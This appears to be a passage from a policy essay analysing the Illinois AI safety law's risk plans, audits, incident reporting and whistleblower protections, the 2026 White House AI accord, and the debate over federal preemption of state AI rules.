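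The Illinois bill passed quickly, but its speed is poor evidence of panic because most of its text followed laws that California and New York had enacted in 2025. Lawmakers announced it on 13 May, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 eight days later, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The House passed it by 110 to 0 the next week, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The Hugging Face breach and Jacob Coxon's resignation came after the signing. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

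**Ranking and cost-benefit analysis.** The main provisions do not require anyone to compare AI with other hazards or to weigh the law's costs against its benefits. Legislators limited the costs by exempting smaller companies from most duties. A lobbyist for startups told them that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers, but the law does not require audits of firms with revenue below $500 million.

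The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model's help with weapons, such as biological weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. Such disasters are far smaller than extinction, so companies and officials have a better chance of finding evidence about them.

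Each large developer must publish a plan for identifying and reducing these risks. The company chooses its own thresholds and can change them later if it publishes the revised plan and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company that breaks its own plan up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The larger fine is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue, so it would not deter a company that expected to earn much more by breaking its plan, though public embarrassment might matter more.

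From January 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must check each year whether it has complied, and the company must publish the report with sensitive details removed. The company pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. A company with a weak plan could pass even a careful audit, because the audit checks compliance, not whether the plan is strict enough. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Better standards would partly address both objections.

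Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but from 2029 a state agency will give legislators anonymised totals each year. Officials will know more than the public, which could prevent needless scares but might also make people suspect a cover-up.

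Employees who assess these risks are protected from retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report dangers internally. These protections directly address the reputational side of a cascade, because an engineer who thinks her colleagues are ignoring a danger can speak up without waiting for someone else to go first.

**False statements.** The Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This covers false reassurance as well as exaggeration. Unlike food disparagement laws, which restrict a product's critics, the rule applies only to the developer, so it does not threaten journalists or campaigners who give warnings.

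The Illinois Act delays its plans and audits until January 2028 and a shorter disclosure duty until 2027. Summaries of the Act differ on when the other duties begin. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) also gives 2028 for incident reporting, though the section that imposes the reporting duty does not mention that date. A delay gives legislators time to correct a hasty law and auditors time to prepare, but it leaves a gap in protection if the danger grows faster than legislators expected.

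### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon's resignation. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to computer systems, have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and make an independent board committee responsible for having problems fixed.

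The outside auditors are supposed to examine whether the safeguards work, which is more useful than checking compliance alone. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass very different examinations. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the agreement has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit or tell the government about an accident.

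The accord will have wasted little if the September alarm was unfounded, but if the alarm was justified, it could do harm by making politicians feel that they have dealt with the problem. Kuran and Sunstein's idea of reputational insurance may explain part of the accord's appeal, since signing it let the companies and the president show concern while giving up little. That is only a guess about their motives, and the companies may still keep their promises.

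The promises have since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House announced target dates after officials met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors should therefore be in place a year before Illinois requires audits, but the accord has no penalty for missing a date.

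Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October. It could do some of what Kuran and Sunstein wanted central review to do. But its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, which gives its members a reason to play down dangers that would justify slowing development.

### Federal law and the future of SB 315

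Congress could override much of SB 315 before the first audit under that law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July. As first written, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the Illinois law. On 19 November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

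Technology companies want a single national rulebook because differing state laws are expensive to follow. At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed federal provision that would block state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal ban on state rules could prevent a state from passing a bad law in a panic, but it would also stop other states from responding to new evidence. Illinois's SB 315 lets companies comply by following a federal standard if the state finds it at least roughly equivalent, including on audits.

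Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and some have considered a select panel or joint committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a panel in order to protect their own powers. Kuran and Sunstein blamed Congress's inability to set priorities on this division into separate committee territories. A panel on AI could bring scattered knowledge together, but its members would have no particular reason to ask whether the money or attention would save more lives elsewhere, because the panel would deal with only one technology.
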